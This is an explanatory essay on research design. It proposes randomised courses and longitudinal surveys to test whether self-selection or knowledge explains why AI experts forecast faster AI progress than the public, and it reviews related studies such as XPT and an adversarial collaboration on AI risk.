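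2. The researchers then offer everyone a paid course of 40 hours over eight weeks, and randomly assign the people who accept. Half use current AI systems for real tasks and read a balanced set of material about AI. The other half spend the same time on another technology, such as hydrogen fuel.
3. At the end, both groups forecast AI and hydrogen again, and a sample of AI experts answers the same questions in the same weeks. Some questions resolve within a year, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete. Others ask about 2040, or about AGI. A proper scoring rule determines the bonuses.
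4. A year later, the researchers score the short-range forecasts and ask everyone the long-range questions again.

Researchers can measure selection directly by asking participants which technology they would like to study. Before the course starts, they can compare the forecasts of people who want to study AI with those of people who would rather study something else. If the people who want to study AI already expect faster AI progress, then interest in AI is linked to earlier forecasts even without a course. Because participants are assigned to courses at random, whatever their preference, the researchers can also check whether enthusiasts draw bolder conclusions than other people from the same material.

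The hydrogen group controls for the effects of being paid to study and practise forecasting for eight weeks while reading the same news as everyone else. If studying hydrogen raises people's expectations for hydrogen by about as many standard deviations as studying AI raises expectations for AI, then immersion in any technology may be enough to raise expectations. Hydrogen suits this test because its recent record is disappointing, so the facts alone would not easily explain why people became more hopeful after studying it.

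### How to read the result

Take the question of what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Suppose the hydrogen group's median is 10% and the experts' is 18%, the same as LEAP's medians for the public and experts. If the AI group's median is 14%, the course accounts for half the gap:

(14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5

The other four points could come from selection, from expertise that takes years to acquire, or from incentives such as an AI salary, and this result couldn't distinguish them. Selection's effect could even be larger than four points, if deeper expertise lowers forecasts and offsets part of it.

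If the AI group reached 18%, ordinary people would have matched the experts after eight weeks, and knowledge could explain the gap without selection. If it reached 22%, experts would be more cautious than informed beginners. A result of 10% would make selection a more likely explanation, though the course might have been too short or failed to hold people's attention.

A course could raise people's forecasts by teaching them facts or by getting them excited, so the higher forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. The short-range scores only partly distinguish the two, because excited forecasters would also score well if AI happened to advance quickly that year. It would be stronger evidence of knowledge if the AI group became better at predicting which measures would rise quickly and which slowly, because excitement alone would tend to raise all the forecasts together.

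The survey should also ask for some forecasts that assume a particular level of AI capability. Karger and colleagues found in their study of economic forecasts that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. The course might change what people think AI will be able to do without changing how quickly they expect employers to use it. If the course raised the forecast of work hours but did not change the forecast that assumes a fixed capability, it probably worked by changing beliefs about capability.

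### How many people would it take?

To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). If d is 0.2, n is about 390.

The sample size needed depends on the forecasting question. If forecasts followed bell curves, LEAP's average gap between experts and the public would be about 0.29 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of a course that closed half of that gap, about 0.145 standard deviations, would take roughly 750 people per group. The gap on driverless cars is wider, at about 0.47 standard deviations, so 280 people per group would be enough to detect half of it.

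Measuring the size of an effect is harder than detecting one. Suppose a study with 390 people per group found that the course explained half the gap on driverless cars. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 80% of the gap, even if the researchers knew the experts' average perfectly. A study of this size could show that knowledge explains some of the gap, but it could hardly establish whether knowledge or something else explains more of it.

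Adjusting for people's initial forecasts would improve on this at no extra cost. If initial and final forecasts had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would remove about half of the variance in the final forecasts. The study could then detect an effect of 0.2 with 200 people per group, or keep all 390 per group and narrow the interval to about 30–70%. Real forecasts include some extreme answers, so the study would probably need more people than this.

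### What could spoil the experiment

The course material is the weak point, because someone has to choose it and even a balanced text can change people's views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These statements were three paragraphs long and concerned policy rather than timelines, but whoever chooses eight weeks of reading has far more room to steer people.

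One remedy is to write two versions of the course, one with readings chosen by a team that expects AGI soon and the other with readings chosen by a team that expects it late. Each team would check the other's facts. If both versions moved forecasts in the same direction, the facts would be a more likely cause than the choice of readings. Neither version should mention experts' predicted dates for AGI, because participants might copy them.

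The public has plenty to learn. In the control group, which read no statement, only 24% correctly said that large language models work by prediction. That is worse than the one-third expected from random guessing among the three possible answers, even though respondents could earn money for answering correctly.

Using AI systems could also make people like them more. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain direct experience of generative AI. The experience made their attitudes to the technology more positive and didn't make them feel more at risk. If people expect faster progress from technology they like, an AI course with a lot of hands-on use could raise forecasts by making students like AI rather than by teaching them about it. Adding a third group that did the reading without using the systems would help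 separate these two effects.

Participants may also adjust their forecasts to please the researchers. After eight weeks of paid study of AI, someone might assume that the people paying her want to hear that it is important. The hydrogen group faces the same temptation about hydrogen. Payment for accuracy discourages such flattery, but not on questions about 2050, which can't be scored for decades. It would help if a separate organisation collected the final forecasts without mentioning the course.

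Dropout can make the course appear to raise forecasts even if it teaches people nothing. For example, half the AI group might forecast 6% at the start and half 14%, for an average of 10%. If 40% of the low forecasters (a fifth of the whole group) get bored and leave, while all the high forecasters stay, the average among those who remain is 11%, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

The researchers should therefore pay everyone they assigned to a group, including people who quit the course, to give final forecasts, and compare the groups as originally assigned. This understates the course's effect, since some of the AI group never finished it, but preserves the benefit of random assignment. If people who quit learned nothing and 80% of the AI group finished, dividing the measured effect by 0.8 would give the effect on those who finished.

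Some people will also refuse to take part, and those who accept an eight-week course are a little unusual. Similarly, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argues that joining a months-long forecasting tournament is odd, and that the experts who joined the XPT were probably unusually open to strange ideas. Since the first survey comes before the offer, the researchers would at least know whether the people who accepted had started with faster forecasts than those who refused.

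Even with these precautions, a 40-hour course would not show the effect of a career in AI. The researchers could offer courses of different lengths and see whether the effect levels off. If 20 hours moved the median to 13% and 80 hours moved it only to 14%, we would have less reason to think that further study would raise it to 18%. But the study would still miss any effect of the colleagues, salary and reputation to protect that come with a career.

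### Following students into the field

A different design waits for people to choose AI for themselves. Researchers would survey a large number of students before they pick a career, then survey them every year and see who enters the field. Suppose they asked the same question about work hours each time and got these averages (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Before choosing a career | Five years later | Change |
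|---|---|---|---|
| Students who entered AI | 13% | 19% | +6 |
| Students who did not | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Gap | 3 points | 8 points | +5 |

Three of the eight points were there before anyone started work, which is consistent with self-selection. The other five appeared later and could come from learning, colleagues or money.

Some of the initial three points could be early knowledge. A student who has been building models since she was fifteen may forecast fast progress because she knows more. The first survey should therefore test what students know, so that researchers can compare future entrants with other students who scored equally well. Some of the later five points might have appeared without the job. A student might read something exciting in her second year, raise her forecast and only then decide to work in AI. Annual surveys would show whether the higher forecast or the decision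 came first.

A study could also use an AI course that has more applicants than places and fills them by lottery. The winners and losers would be equally keen to begin with, so any later difference between them would come from winning a place. This would measure the effect of learning on people who want to learn about AI, while the randomised course measures the effect on people in general.

This design needs many students, because few will end up in AI. If 3% of 10,000 students did, the researchers would have 300 entrants and could detect an initial difference of about 0.16 standard deviations with 80% power. With 1,000 students, they would have only 30 entrants, and the difference would have to be about half a standard deviation for them to detect it with the same power. They should also keep surveying people who leave the field, because selection can continue after entry.

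The study would take most of a decade, and the answer might not apply to today's experts. When AI was unfashionable, people who doubted it had little reason to enter the field. Now the field pays very well, so it may attract students with no strong opinion about AI's future. Selection could therefore be weaker among students starting now than among the people who answer expert surveys.

Asking current experts what they expected before they entered the field is quicker but unreliable, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Forecasts recorded at the time would be better evidence. Metaculus users who later took jobs in AI may have left some, though people who forecast AI as a hobby were already interested in it. LEAP can't provide such forecasts, because its experts had entered their fields long before their first survey.

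### What months of debate did to superforecasters

No study appears to have used either of these designs to isolate the effect of self-selection. The closest studies put informed people who disagree in touch with each other, or give the public a small amount of information.

The XPT did the first of these for four months in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

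If superforecasters gave low numbers only because they hadn't heard the experts' arguments, hearing them should have raised those numbers. But it isn't clear how much they heard. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants complain that written threads were a poor way to argue, that feedback often took more than a week, and that other people's notes were hard to follow. One participant suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn. Another commenter cites dropout rates of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts.

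The institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with several of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, above 10%.

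This project also seems to be the closest anyone has come to having superforecasters study AI in depth. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, along with other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Each skeptic also had a call every two weeks with a concerned participant. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31.

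| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small convergence may have had little to do with the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously. The project had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how the forecasts would have changed without it.

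Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he knows of no evidence that the two groups would have agreed even after 1,000 hours, but there is also no evidence that they would have kept disagreeing.

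The choice of participants weakens the case that knowledge can't explain why experts and superforecasters differ. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already been through the XPT without changing their minds, so the pool probably excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% also shouldn't expect to move much. If she reasons consistently, she must think there is at most a one-in-ten chance that she will ever raise her forecast to 1%.

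More importantly, these were forecasts of catastrophe, not timelines. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They could still have expected it at different times, since someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both say 90%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues don't give either group's dates from before the reading, so the project can't show whether 80 hours of study changed them.

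People are stubborn in this way about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

New data may work better than argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated biological risks before and after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The range of their forecasts narrowed notably. But they saw each other's forecasts at the same time as the results, so some may have been responding to the group rather than the evidence.

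### What a little information does to the public

In the experiment most relevant to timelines, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by a given year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

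People who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the specific date they saw did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. This null result is somewhat informative because, if the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Only the 2060 text made people significantly more worried about losing jobs, perhaps because they found it easier to believe.

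So most people don't adopt a date just because a survey attributes it to experts. This is weak evidence about whether they would change their minds if they knew what experts know, because a date comes without the reasons for it and a sceptical reader may dismiss it as hype. Predicting when one's own job will disappear is also different from predicting what AI will be able to do.

A live event had a much larger effect, though on a different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk with a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who were already more familiar with the subject shifted less (correlation of −0.38).

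That pattern could mean that the talk taught newcomers things the others already knew, or that newcomers are easier to sway. The event had no comparison group, and the attendees had chosen to go to a talk about AI and extinction. Their median was 50% before the talk, twice the initial median of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, although the two questions differed. A follow-up survey months later would have shown how much of the rise lasted.

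At least one more experiment is planned. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that received ethics approval from Cornell University in June 2026, has a planned sample of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The trial's analysis plan isn't public, so it isn't clear whether participants will forecast any dates.
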